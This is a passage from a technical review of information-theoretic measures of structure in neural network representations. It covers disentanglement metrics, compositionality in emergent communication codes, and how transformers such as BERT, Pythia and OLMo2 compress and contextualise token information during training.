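Another approach is to report separate scores. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (Dang-Nhu, 2021) describes a framework by Eastwood and Williams that computes two scores from how important each coordinate is for predicting each factor. The disentanglement score is high if each coordinate matters for only one factor, and the completeness score is high if only one coordinate matters for each factor. If one coordinate encodes both factors, completeness is 1 and disentanglement is 0. A third score measures how accurately the coordinates predict the factors. Dang-Nhu extends the framework to groups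 of coordinates, to test whether a model represents each object in a scene separately.

Do and Tran also criticise the division by H(L_k) because it favours factors with low entropy. For a rare property with an entropy of 0.1 bits, a gap of 0.08 bits gives a score of 0.8, while a gap of 0.7 bits on a balanced two-way factor gives a score of only 0.7.

### A test of 12,000 models

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, tested whether models can learn disentangled representations without labels. They first proved that this is impossible without assumptions about the models and the data.

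The simplest case has two independent factors that follow normal distributions with the same variance. Rotating them by 45° gives two new variables with the same joint distribution. A generator that reverses the rotation before drawing an image would produce the same images from the new variables as the original generator does from the old ones. A method that learns only from the images therefore can't tell which pair of variables produced them. If its representation has one coordinate for each variable in one pair, each coordinate mixes the two variables in the other pair. Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such transformations exist for two or more independent, continuous factors, whatever their distributions.

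The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, because a model's built-in biases may happen to suit the data. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of variational autoencoder on seven datasets. They used six regularisation strengths for each kind and repeated every combination with 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. All had the same basic architecture and ten coordinates.

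The training method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average, and the method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. Locatello and colleagues attribute the remaining 41% to the random seed. They also compared the settings that scored best in one run with a randomly chosen model. The chosen settings did at least as well 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and measure, 59.3% on a different dataset, and 54.9% when both the dataset and the measure changed. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, were not a reliable way to choose settings either.

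Locatello and colleagues compared six disentanglement measures, including the MIG. All except modularity were correlated with each other, strongly on three versions of dSprites and mildly on the other datasets. The MIG correlated especially strongly with the disentanglement score of Eastwood and Williams. An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), emphasizes the disagreements more and reports systematic differences between the measures.

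The results also complicate the explanation of disentanglement given by Chen and colleagues, who had found it closely related to low total correlation. Total correlation measures how far a set of coordinates is from being independent. Locatello and colleagues confirmed that stronger regularisation generally reduced the total correlation of values sampled from the encoder's distributions. But the total correlation of the distributions' means, which researchers usually use as the representation, generally rose.

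Locatello and colleagues tested whether the scores predicted usefulness by training simple classifiers to recover the factors from each representation. Higher disentanglement scores correlated with higher accuracy on the dSprites datasets and to some extent on one other dataset, but not on the rest. Even where there is a correlation, disentanglement may not cause the higher accuracy, because some of the scores may partly measure how much information the representation contains.

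A more specific hope was that classifiers would need fewer training examples if they used disentangled representations. Locatello and colleagues divided each classifier's accuracy with 100 examples by its accuracy with 10,000, and found that higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably go with a higher ratio. The ratio can favour the worse representation, which weakens this evidence. A representation that gives accuracies of 40% and 50% has a ratio of 0.8, while one that gives 60% and 90% has a ratio of 0.67. Locatello and colleagues also caution that few of their models were reliably disentangled, so the result might differ for models trained with labels.

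### Comparing whole representation spaces

All the measures above compare coordinates with the experimenter's own factors. Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024), in *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces*, instead compare representations with each other. If U and V are two representations of the same data, they measure their similarity as

$$\mathrm{NMI}(U,V)=\frac{I(U;V)}{\sqrt{I(U;U')\,I(V;V')}}$$

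where U′ and V′ are second, independent draws from the same encoders. Earlier versions of this formula used the entropies H(U) and H(V) in the denominator, which doesn't work for a noisy encoder. Suppose a coordinate records whether an image shows a square or a heart, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Two independent draws disagree 18% of the time and share only 0.32 bits, while the entropy of each is 1 bit. Under the old formula, the coordinate's similarity to itself would be 0.32. Under the new one it is 1.

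Murphy and colleagues applied this to groups of 50 models with ten coordinates each, comparing every coordinate with every other. On dSprites, weakly regularised models had little in common except a coordinate for size. With stronger regularisation, coordinates for size, horizontal position and vertical position recurred across the group.

On Cars3D, a collection of images of cars, separately trained models repeatedly divided the information into the same seven pieces, but these didn't match the three factors used to generate the images. Several pieces contained part of the information about which car the image showed, and three of them mixed this with the camera position. Such mixing would lower the MIG, which doesn't measure whether separately trained models divide the information in the same way. A representation with a low MIG may therefore still have consistent structure that the experimenter's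 labels don't describe.

Comparing entire representations, instead of single coordinates, was less informative for Cars3D. Most models gave nearly all of the roughly 18,000 images distinguishable representations, so these models' representations contained almost the full entropy of the dataset and were trivially similar. The deterministic networks in the information bottleneck dispute had the same problem.

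### Codes that networks invent

In the second kind of experiment, a sender network receives a meaning, such as "Ollie loves Osgood", and produces a string of symbols. A receiver network tries to reconstruct the meaning from the string. The two networks start with no shared code, and training rewards both when the reconstruction succeeds. Researchers want to know whether the resulting code is compositional, which means the meaning of a message depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine.

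Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, measured this with a conditional entropy. Their sender described six concepts with ten possible values each, using a string of between 19 and 25 bits. The analyst divides the positions in the string into groups z[p_i], one for each concept C_i, and computes

$$\mathrm{re}=\min_{p}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{H(C_i\mid z[p_i])}{H(C_i)}$$

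where N is the number of concepts and the minimum is over all ways of forming the groups. This residual entropy is 0 if every concept has its own part of the string, and 1 if no division of the string accounts for any concept. Each term equals 1 − I(C_i; z[p_i])/H(C_i), so it is one minus the normalised mutual information between a concept and its part of the message.

A compositional code needs more bits but less memory than a code that numbers every combination. With five shapes and five colours, numbering the 25 combinations takes 5 bits and a table of 25 entries, while encoding shape and colour separately takes 6 bits but only 10 entries. The six concepts in the experiment need at least 20 bits, or 24 if each concept has a separate code. With 24 bits, all but the smallest networks could learn a perfectly compositional code. Larger networks could also do so with fewer bits, which requires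 concepts to share parts of the string.

Resnick and colleagues expected very large networks to memorise the training examples instead of learning a compositional code. This rarely happened, even with 1.5 million parameters. One network with 971,400 parameters reproduced every training example but failed on every validation example, and its code had high residual entropy.

### Why compositionality seemed not to matter

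Other researchers found that codes could work well for new meanings without appearing compositional. A common measure of compositionality was topographic similarity, which *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) defines as the correlation between distances among meanings and those among the corresponding messages. According to the same review, researchers also borrowed methods from work on disentangled images. One resulting measure, positional disentanglement, is high if each position in a message refers to only one part of the meaning.

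*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) reports that codes with more than 98% accuracy on new meanings ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 in topographic similarity and from 0.02 to 0.72 in positional disentanglement. It concludes that compositionality is not necessary for generalisation, although high positional disentanglement seemed to be sufficient. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov, 2020) likewise found that non-compositional codes could generalise as well as compositional ones or better, depending on the task.

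Conklin offers another explanation in the thesis chapter based on *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, a paper with Smith. Natural languages are compositional but irregular, and the earlier measures penalise irregularity. If a code has two symbols for "Ollie", two messages about Ollie may have few symbols in common, which lowers topographic similarity even though the receiver can still combine either symbol with the rest of the message.

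To test this, Conklin trained networks on meanings with a subject, a verb and an object. Each had 25 possible values, giving 15,625 meanings, and each message had up to six characters from an alphabet of 26. The analysis starts from the probability of each character at each position, given one part of the meaning, and measures four kinds of variation between 0 and 1:

- **Synonymy** is the entropy of the characters used for a given word, such as "Ollie" as subject, at the position where that entropy is lowest. If "Ollie" is equally often A or B there, the entropy is 1 bit. Dividing by the maximum, log₂ 26, gives 0.21.
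- **Homonymy** is the entropy of the words that a given character can stand for, again at the position where it is lowest.
- **Word-order freedom** is high if no position consistently encodes a given role, such as the subject. Conklin averages the character entropies over all words in that role and takes the lowest value at any position.
- **Entanglement** is high if two roles, such as subject and verb, affect the same positions to a similar degree.

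The networks had hidden layers of 250, 500 or 800 units. The table shows averages over 20 training runs for each size, taken at the point where the code generalised best. The harder test contains combinations chosen to differ systematically from those in training.

| | 250 units | 500 units | 800 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary new meanings | 97.5% | 97.7% | 97.5% |
| Accuracy on the harder test | 72.9% | 82.1% | 81.3% |
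| Synonymy | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Homonymy | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Word-order freedom | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Entanglement | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Positional disentanglement | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Larger networks developed more variable codes, and size correlated with each kind of variation at 0.67 to 0.69. Conklin compares this with the theory that people make language more regular because their memory is limited. Topographic similarity and positional disentanglement fell as size increased, with correlations of −0.63 and −0.71. Conklin concludes that these two measures track regularity.

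Early in training, more regular codes generalised better, but this relationship faded once the codes were regular enough for the task. A study that compares only successful codes at the end of training could therefore find no link between regularity and generalisation, even if the codes needed some regularity to succeed. Even the most regular code had an average variation of 0.43, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in nearly regular codes.

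Conklin's claim that the codes are compositional is harder to test, because it rests on treating generalisation as evidence of compositionality, which rules out a code that generalises without being compositional. The codes themselves provide some independent support. Even in the smallest network's run with the freest word order, verbs tended to come at the start of the message, subjects in the middle and objects at the end.

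The variation measures also examine one position at a time, so a code that follows a rule can score as irregular. Suppose colour and shape each have ten values, numbered 0 to 9. A code gives the colour in the first position and the last digit of colour plus shape in the second. A receiver that has learned to subtract can decode every combination, including new ones. Yet for any shape, all ten digits are equally common in both positions, so synonymy for shape is at its maximum. Residual entropy is 0.5, because the second position gives no information about shape without the first. The code is systematic, though whether it is compositional depends on the definition.

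A later review, *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), accepts Conklin and Smith's reanalysis and concludes that there was probably no real mismatch between networks and humans. It also describes experiments in which researchers set how structured a language was before anyone learned it. Humans, small recurrent networks and GPT-3 all benefited from more compositional structure. These experiments give more direct evidence that structure helps learning than comparisons of emergent codes do, because the researchers varied the structure themselves.

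### From generated data to natural data

When the generating factors are known, researchers can check whether a measure detects structure. Conklin built a perfectly regular code, whose average variation was 0.03, and a random one, which scored 0.99. The regular code also had a positional disentanglement of 1, but its topographic similarity was only 0.62, so a topographic similarity well below 1 doesn't by itself indicate irregularity. These checks cover only the two extremes, and don't show whether a code with an average variation of 0.5 is meaningfully halfway between them.

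Natural data also lack the independent factors that most of these experiments rely on. Dang-Nhu quotes a warning by Kim and Mnih, who developed one of the image measures, that their definition of disentanglement suits synthetic data better than most realistic datasets. Do and Tran give the example of face photographs, where beards and short hair tend to occur together.

Suppose half the people in a collection have beards, half have short hair, and the two properties agree for 90% of people. If a network records each property perfectly in its own coordinate, the beard coordinate contains 1 bit of information about beards, and the hair coordinate contains 0.53 bits because the properties are correlated. The MIG is therefore only 0.47, although this is the kind of representation the measure is meant to score highly. An analyst who didn't know how the properties were related couldn't tell this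 network from one that had mixed two independent factors.

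## Small transformers trained from scratch

Conklin and Smith measured regularity, variation and disentanglement in small transformers throughout training. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, updates each token's vector in every layer using the vectors of other tokens. These transformers translated English sentences into formal expressions of their meaning. Programs had generated the sentences from fixed rules, so Conklin and Smith could test the networks on new combinations of words from the training data.

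### The networks and their tasks

Each network had a two-layer encoder, which produced one hidden state per token, and a one-layer decoder, which generated the formal expression from these states. Conklin and Smith measured the encoder's hidden states, which had 64, 128 or 256 coordinates. They trained networks of each size from random weights, using ten seeds.

Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023) designed SLOG, the smaller of the two datasets, to test whether a network can interpret unfamiliar sentence structures made of familiar parts. The 32,755 training examples include relative clauses that describe an object, as in "Emma saw the dog that Max held", but none that describe a subject. The test set includes sentences that do, such as "The dog that Max saw ran". It covers 17 kinds of new structure, with 1,000 sentences for each.

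The other dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), contains questions that a network must turn into database queries, many of them about films. (Conklin and Smith describe the queries as SQL, but they are in a different query language, SPARQL.) Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, generated the questions and recorded which rules produced each one. They then divided the questions so that individual rules were about equally common in training and testing, but combinations of rules were not. They measured the difference between the two sets as

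$$D=1-\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\,q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

where p and q are the frequencies of a rule or combination in training and in testing. D is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the sets have nothing in common. For individual rules, α is 0.5. For combinations it is 0.1, so it matters mainly whether a combination occurs in training at all, and less how often. In MCD2, the division that Conklin and Smith used, D is 0.02 for rules and 0.713 for combinations. The training set has about 96,000 questions.

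The networks with 128 coordinates were correct on 7.6% of the CFQ test and 27.8% of the SLOG test. These low scores do not indicate a fault in training. Keysers and colleagues found that a transformer scored 98.5% when the CFQ questions were divided at random, but averaged 17.9% over three divisions like MCD2. *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) reports scores of 4% to 10% on MCD2 for several kinds of transformer.

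On SLOG, the best transformer that Li and colleagues tested scored 40.6%, and a parser with built-in rules for combining meanings scored 70.8%. Conklin and Smith's measurements therefore describe transformers that mastered their training data but failed most of the harder test. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) later reported 67.3%, close to the parser's score, for a network that repeatedly applies learned local rules.

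### How to read the final values

The table shows the measures at the end of training for the networks with 128 coordinates, averaged over ten runs. "Information" is Conklin and Smith's name for the normalised entropy of the hidden states.

| | CFQ: part of speech | CFQ: token | CFQ: bigram | SLOG: part of speech | SLOG: token | SLOG: bigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
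| Variation | 0.936 | 0.900 | 0.837 | 0.920 | 0.850 | 0.754 |
| Regularity | 0.017 | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0.107 | 0.097 |
| Disentanglement | 0.071 | 0.196 | 0.241 | 0.148 | 0.353 | 0.373 |

Information is the same for every label set within a dataset because it doesn't involve labels. For tokens and parts of speech, variation and regularity add up to information, as in 0.900 + 0.053 = 0.953 for CFQ tokens. For bigrams they don't add up to information, because the reported regularity is apparently only what the previous token adds to the current one (0.900 − 0.837 = 0.063 on CFQ).

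On this reading, the current token accounts for about 6% of the entropy of the hidden states on CFQ, the previous token accounts for another 7%, and 88% remains. On SLOG, 79% remains. The remainder includes the effect of the rest of the sentence and any structure the estimator misses.

A token regularity of 0.053 is an average over single coordinates. With 50 bins, it would correspond to 0.30 bits per coordinate, or 38 bits for all 128 coordinates if their information were independent. Identifying one of 1,000 tokens takes only 10 bits, so the whole vector may identify its token even if much of the coordinates' information overlaps.

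### The first thousand steps

Conklin and Smith describe two phases, as the 2017 study of small classifiers did. The step numbers below are for the 128-coordinate networks on CFQ. Networks of other sizes changed phase at different times.

In the first phase, training accuracy reached its maximum by about step 1,000. Between steps 100 and 1,000, regularity and disentanglement rose for both tokens and parts of speech. Hidden states for the same token became more predictable, and those for different tokens overlapped less. Bigram regularity and disentanglement fell over the same period, so the previous token made less difference to the hidden state.

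Conklin and Smith trained 100 networks with 128 coordinates on SLOG and compared them at each step to find out whether training favours this structure. The training loss measures prediction error, so a negative correlation with it means that networks with more of a given property tended to perform better. The strongest correlation for disentanglement was −0.71 when the labels were parts of speech and −0.58 when they were tokens.

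From step 100 to step 200, networks with a lower loss had higher values for all four token measures, including variation. Variation and regularity can rise together only if the overall entropy rises, so the better networks had spread their hidden states more evenly. From about step 280 to step 600, the better networks instead had less variation, but still had higher regularity and disentanglement. After step 600, none of the measures consistently correlated with the loss.

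Conklin and Smith take these results as a sign that the training objective selects for structure, and more strongly for parts of speech than for tokens. A simpler possible explanation for the correlations is that some networks learn faster than others. Suppose all 100 networks go through the same changes, but some are 50 steps behind. At any step, the networks that are ahead will have both a lower loss and higher disentanglement, even if disentanglement does nothing to reduce the loss. Comparing networks at the same loss instead of the same step would remove much of this effect. A more direct test would add a penalty that discourages disentanglement and check whether the loss falls more slowly.

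The difference between −0.71 and −0.58 is also weak evidence about what the objective favours. These are rank correlations, which measure how consistently two orderings agree, so a noisier measure has a weaker correlation even if the objective favours both properties equally.

### Compression and context

From step 1,000 onwards, the entropy of the hidden states fell, which Conklin and Smith call compression. Bigram regularity rose and token regularity fell. These changes took thousands of steps. Accuracy on the harder test began to rise only about 10,000 steps after training accuracy reached its maximum.

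The compression was small in absolute terms. Normalised entropy, which cannot exceed 1, ended at 0.953 on CFQ, so it fell by at most 0.047. This fall doesn't necessarily mean that hidden states clustered, because a few extreme values could have widened the bins.

Conklin says that the growing influence of context forces token regularity down, but this doesn't follow from the algebra. Information about the previous token could come from the large remainder instead, leaving token regularity unchanged. If token regularity fell, that is therefore an empirical finding about these networks.

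The definition of bigram regularity matters here too. Suppose information stays at 0.95 and bigram variation at 0.84, while token variation rises from 0.88 to 0.90. Token regularity falls from 0.07 to 0.05, and bigram regularity, calculated as in the table, rises from 0.04 to 0.06. Both changes follow from the rise in token variation, so they are not separate findings. The hidden states contain no more information about the bigram than before, because the two regularities still add up to 0.11.

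This affects Conklin and Smith's conclusion that, unlike in earlier work, mutual information with the input increased late in training, at the level of bigrams. If their training curves use the same definition as the table, a rising bigram curve shows that the previous token had more influence on the hidden state, not that the hidden state contained more information about the two tokens together. That information would increase only if bigram regularity rose by more than token regularity fell.

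Conklin adds that test accuracy on CFQ began to rise at about the same time as bigram regularity and disentanglement. A connection is plausible because the test puts familiar words in new contexts, and a network may do better if its hidden states separate contexts clearly. Across the ten final runs, networks with more bigram structure also tended to generalise better. But many things change slowly over thousands of steps, so two increases that start together need not be cause and effect. Accuracy also rose to only 7.6%.

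Networks other than Conklin and Smith's have also improved late in training on this kind of test. *The Devil is in the Detail* reports that accuracy on the harder test of COGS, the dataset that SLOG extends, kept rising during training while the test loss rose. Both can rise together if a network gets more answers right but becomes more confident in its wrong ones. An experimenter who stopped training when the test loss began to rise would miss the improvement.

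### Robustness to noise as an explanation

Conklin and Smith call the second phase "robustness to noise". They argue that once the loss is near its minimum, most of the remaining change in the weights is noise from the random batches. To keep the loss from rising again, the hidden states must then encode the input in a way that small random changes to the weights don't disrupt. They conclude that the networks compress their representations in response to these noisy updates.

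The researchers measured the entropy of the hidden states, how those states related to three sets of labels, the loss and the accuracy. They didn't report the noise in the updates or test how well the networks withstood changes to their weights. Their description of late updates as noise comes from the 2017 study of small classifiers. Their own evidence for it is that the measures stopped correlating with the loss, but this would happen anyway once all the networks had nearly the same loss, because there would be little variation left to correlate with.

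Theory shows that noise can simplify representations. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) models the noise in updates as random noise in a network's output weights. For a hidden state h, output weights w and a correct answer y, adding noise ξ with variance σ² to each weight gives an average squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-(w+\xi)\cdot h)^2\big]=(y-w\cdot h)^2+\sigma^2\|h\|^2$$

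The last term penalises large hidden states. Any part of h that doesn't help predict y increases the penalty without reducing the error, so training tends to remove it.

However, Conklin and Smith's estimator could miss this kind of compression, because the bins shrink along with the hidden states. The theory explains why directions that are irrelevant to the task might disappear, but the 2024 experiment found that values became less evenly distributed within their range. Using the theory to explain this finding requires showing why noise would also change the shape of the distribution.

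An experiment could vary the noise directly. *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017) gives the scale of the noise in ordinary stochastic gradient descent as

$$g=\varepsilon\left(\frac{N}{B}-1\right)$$

where ε is the learning rate (the size of each step), N is the number of training examples and B is the number in each batch. With CFQ's 96,000 questions, increasing the batch from 100 to 1,000 at the same learning rate would reduce the noise roughly tenfold. Transformers usually use a different optimiser, Adam, which rescales the updates, so the formula would only be a guide.

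*A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) compares image classifiers trained at learning rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with the batch size fixed at 20, and then at different batch sizes with the learning rate fixed. Higher learning rates led to stronger compression and a flatter loss, meaning that the loss rose less when the weights changed. Varying the batch size showed the same broad link between flatness and compression. These results fit Conklin and Smith's explanation, although the networks and compression measures differed.

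Changing the learning rate or batch size also changes more than the noise. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (2026) points out that the learning rate affects the whole path the weights take, and that batch size affects how likely a batch is to contain rare examples. In *Stochastic Collapse* (2023), batch size had a much less regular effect than learning rate on how far image networks simplified, although the two should have had parallel effects.

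A cleaner test would be to save each network at step 1,000 and continue training three copies of it: one as before, one with much larger batches, and one with random noise added to its weights after each update. If noise causes the compression, entropy should fall fastest in the third copy and slowest in the second. If it falls equally in all three, something else must be the cause. One possibility is the loss, which can keep falling slightly after accuracy reaches its maximum. Another is dropout, a common training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so adds its own noise.

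A second test would measure robustness directly by adding noise to the weights of networks saved at different points in the second phase, in proportion to the size of the weights, and recording how much the loss increased. On Conklin and Smith's account, this increase should shrink as training continues. If this test succeeded but the first failed, the networks would have become more robust, but not because of noisy updates.

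### Alphabets and signal length

The larger networks performed better on both datasets. They also compressed more, and had lower regularity and disentanglement for tokens and parts of speech, but their bigrams were more disentangled. The compression interested Conklin and Smith because it seems to conflict with a common view of human learning, in which people find general rules because their memory is too limited to store every case. On that view, one might expect the smaller networks to compress more.

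Conklin and Smith explain the result by comparing a hidden state to a coded message, where each coordinate is a position and the bins are the letters of the alphabet. A code for 1,024 messages needs two positions if the alphabet has 32 letters, but ten if it has only two, as in Morse code. The longer code is easier to read when there is noise because its letters are further apart. If the letters are evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, the letters of a two-letter alphabet are 2 units apart, while neighboring letters in a 32-letter alphabet are only 0.065 units apart. A disturbance of 0.1 would turn one letter into another in the 32-letter alphabet but not in the two-letter one. Conklin and Smith suggest that larger networks, which have more coordinates, can use a smaller alphabet in each one and so become more robust.

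The measured entropies are much higher than a code with few symbols, such as Morse code, would produce. With 50 bins, a coordinate that used about 42 of them equally often would have a normalised entropy of 0.953, while one that used only two equally often would have 0.18. A lower entropy wouldn't necessarily mean that a coordinate takes fewer distinct levels. A million values from a bell-shaped distribution would have a normalised entropy of about 0.78, although they don't form separate clusters. A histogram of each coordinate would show whether its values gather at a few levels.

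The comparison also concerns single coordinates, not whole hidden states. The hidden states of a network with 256 coordinates may have higher total entropy than those of a network with 64, even if each coordinate has slightly less. The difference depends on how much information the coordinates share, which binning each coordinate separately can't detect. As with the phases of training, Conklin and Smith didn't test whether the larger networks were more robust. Adding the same relative noise to the hidden states of all three sizes would be a simple check.

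### Changing what the network predicts

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained networks with the same architecture, data and initial weights on three objectives: translation, next-token prediction, and masked language modelling, in which the network fills in tokens that have been hidden or replaced. Because only the objective varied, it is easier to say what caused the differences they found. They followed token information across the layers of trained networks, whereas Conklin and Smith followed it across training steps.

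Voita and colleagues collected hidden states for five million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens. They used k-means to group the states in each layer into 10,000 clusters, and computed the mutual information between a state's cluster and its input token. This information declined towards the top layers in the network that predicted the next token, and declined much less in the translation network. In the masked language model, it first declined and then recovered in the top two layers.

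The recovery is consistent with the data processing inequality because the inequality applies to an entire layer, and Voita and colleagues measured the hidden state at a single position. Information about a token can pass to the hidden states of its neighbours and return in a later layer.

In this measurement, the masked network received the same token it had to predict, so information about the input and information about the answer were identical. To separate them, Voita and colleagues looked at positions where they had replaced the original token with a random one. Information about the random token declined from layer to layer, while information about the original token, which the network had to predict from the context, increased.

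Sampling error biases these estimates upward to some extent. The approximate formula gives a bias of 1 nat if every token can land in every cluster, compared with a maximum of 6.9 nats for 1,000 tokens. Real tokens occupy far fewer clusters, so the bias is smaller. It is largest in layers where different tokens mix most, which would make the loss of token information look smaller than it is.

Voita and colleagues were cautious about estimating mutual information from samples, so they also checked the result without clusters. They took 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words, added 9,000 occurrences of similar words, and counted how often the nearest hidden states belonged to the same word. The nearest neighbours of "is", for example, could be other occurrences of "is" or occurrences of "are" and "was". The results closely matched the mutual information curves for all three objectives. In a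 separate comparison, networks trained on different objectives differed much more than networks that differed only in their initial weights.

Conklin and Smith's encoder resembles the translation network, because a decoder uses its hidden states to write an output. The decoder needs information about each word's role in the sentence as well as its identity. For "Emma saw the dog", the formal expression must record that Emma did the seeing, which depends on the rest of the sentence. The task could therefore make hidden states more dependent on context even without noise. This pressure would be weak once the loss was close to its minimum, but the second phase lasted for thousands of steps, so it could still have had an effect.

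The objective also affects which labels are useful. In the network that predicted the next token, hidden states in the upper layers increasingly reflected the next token, and the previous token became less important. Bigram labels that pair each token with its predecessor would therefore account for less of these states. The residual would grow because the labels omit the next token, but an analyst might conclude that the upper layers were less structured.

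## Released language models during training and across sizes

Conklin and Smith could choose the data, task and size of the networks they measured. Analysts of large language models rarely can, because training one costs too much, so they use models that others have released. Some developers also publish checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training. An analyst can run the same text through every checkpoint to see how the measures change. However, released models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, such as how much text they were trained on.

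### Short labels for long contexts

The natural input label for a model that reads from left to right is the entire preceding text, but almost every long text occurs only once. Conklin and colleagues therefore "back off" to shorter labels, using the last token, bigram, trigram or quadgram (four tokens). The term "back off" comes from older language models, which switched to a shorter context when a longer one had never occurred in their data. Conklin and colleagues instead compute a separate value for each width.

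They label the output in the same way, with the tokens that follow. In "she paid the cheque into the bank", the output label for "cheque" is "into" at the token level and "into the" at the bigram level. Labelling more than one following token makes sense even though the model predicts only the next one, because later positions use the hidden state of "cheque" for their own predictions. During training, errors in those predictions also change how the model computes that state.

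With X as the input label, Y as the output label and Z as the hidden state, Conklin and colleagues call I(X;Z) complexity and I(Y;Z) expressivity. These are the two axes of the information plane. Their ratio is optimality:

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{I(Y;Z)}{I(X;Z)}$$

Both quantities are averages over all layers, which can hide large differences between layers. Suppose one layer has a complexity of 0.20 and an expressivity of 0.05, and a later layer has 0.10 and 0.09. The first layer's optimality is 0.25 and the later layer's is 0.90, but the ratio of the averages is 0.47, which describes neither layer. Such differences are likely, because Voita and colleagues found that lower layers mostly reflect the current token and upper layers increasingly reflect the next one.

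Models also differ in width. Conklin reports a layer entropy, computed from whole hidden states, and a subspace entropy, averaged over blocks of 32 coordinates. Using blocks makes models of different widths comparable but loses any structure that spans several blocks. Conklin tested this on artificial distributions and considers the loss small.

### BERT and Pythia during training

BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns to fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides. Conklin used 256,000 sentences from Wikipedia to measure five BERT models, which differed only in their random seeds, throughout 2 million training steps.

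During the first 100,000 steps, the hidden states of different tokens separated. After that, token disentanglement fell substantially, while bigram and trigram disentanglement rose. Conklin calls this contextualisation, in which a token's hidden states spread out according to their contexts and begin to overlap with those of other tokens.

In Conklin and Smith's small transformers, bigram regularity could rise just because token regularity fell, given how they apparently calculated it. That explanation doesn't work here, because Conklin's disentanglement for bigrams uses all the information in the bigram, including that in the current token. It can rise while token disentanglement falls only if the previous token adds more information than the current token loses.

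The overall entropy of BERT's hidden states fluctuated but did not show the lasting decline seen in the small transformers. Conklin suggests that BERT may have had too little training, or that large language models may behave differently from networks trained on a single task.

For comparison, Conklin measured five seeds of Pythia 410M, which predicts the next token. The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia models for scientific study and saved many checkpoints from the first thousand steps. Overall entropy first fell sharply and then rose as the hidden states became more predictable from their tokens. At the low point, token, bigram and trigram labels together left about 75% of the entropy unexplained. A long period of contextualisation followed, and overall entropy fell again late in training. BERT may have gone through the same early changes, but its checkpoints are 20,000 steps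 apart, which is too far apart to show them.

It's hard to say why Pythia compressed and BERT didn't, because they have different objectives and training data, and only BERT reads text in both directions. They also differ in size. The BERT models are the base version, which has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, whereas Pythia 410M has 24 layers, although Conklin describes them as similar in scale, with the same number of layers.

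### Size, width and depth

Conklin also compared fully trained Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Layer entropy rose steadily with size, but the fixed temperature can inflate this measure in wide models. Subspace entropy fell again among the largest models, and its value for the 12-billion-parameter model was almost the same as for the smallest. Larger models had a smaller share of token information, a larger share of bigram and trigram information, and a larger residual.

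All the Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. That is about 21,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest, so the largest models may be at an earlier stage of learning. They are also deeper and wider than the small ones.

Conklin separated the effects of width and depth by using a set of small BERT models in which one varies while the other stays fixed. The table shows the results for blocks of 32 coordinates.

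| | Wider (128 to 768 coordinates, 12 layers) | Deeper (2 to 12 layers, 768 coordinates) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bigram and trigram information | Rises strongly | Rises |
| Token disentanglement | Falls | Falls |
| Bigram and trigram disentanglement | Rises | No clear change |
| Residual | Less affected | Rises more |

The fall in token disentanglement with width may reflect the way Conklin divided the hidden states. Identifying one of 1,000 equally common tokens takes about 10 bits. The four blocks of the narrowest model would need to provide at least 2.5 bits each, but the 24 blocks of the widest only 0.4. Each block could therefore contain less information about the token even if the whole hidden state still identified it perfectly. This dilution should also lower bigram disentanglement, which instead rose with width, so the bigram result is more convincing.

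The effect of depth depends partly on averaging over layers. The layer next to the input, where token information is usually highest, gets half the weight in a two-layer network's average but only a twelfth in a 12-layer network's. The average could therefore fall with depth even if the first layer were the same in both networks. Comparing layers at the same relative depth would help show whether adding layers changes the representations themselves.

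### OLMo2 in the information plane

OLMo2 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes many checkpoints. Conklin and colleagues measured the models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 10,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages that is also part of OLMo2's training data.

In the 7-billion-parameter model with token labels, complexity and expressivity first rose together. Complexity then fell while expressivity stayed about the same, so optimality rose. This second phase began roughly when the model's prediction error stopped falling quickly. Conklin and colleagues see the two phases as the fitting and compression phases that the information bottleneck theory predicts. With trigram and quadgram labels, complexity and expressivity both fell in the second phase. Conklin and colleagues suggest this is because longer stretches of preceding and following text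 are so alike that a model can hardly compress one without the other. The two phases also appeared when they replaced C4 with instruction data or exam questions.

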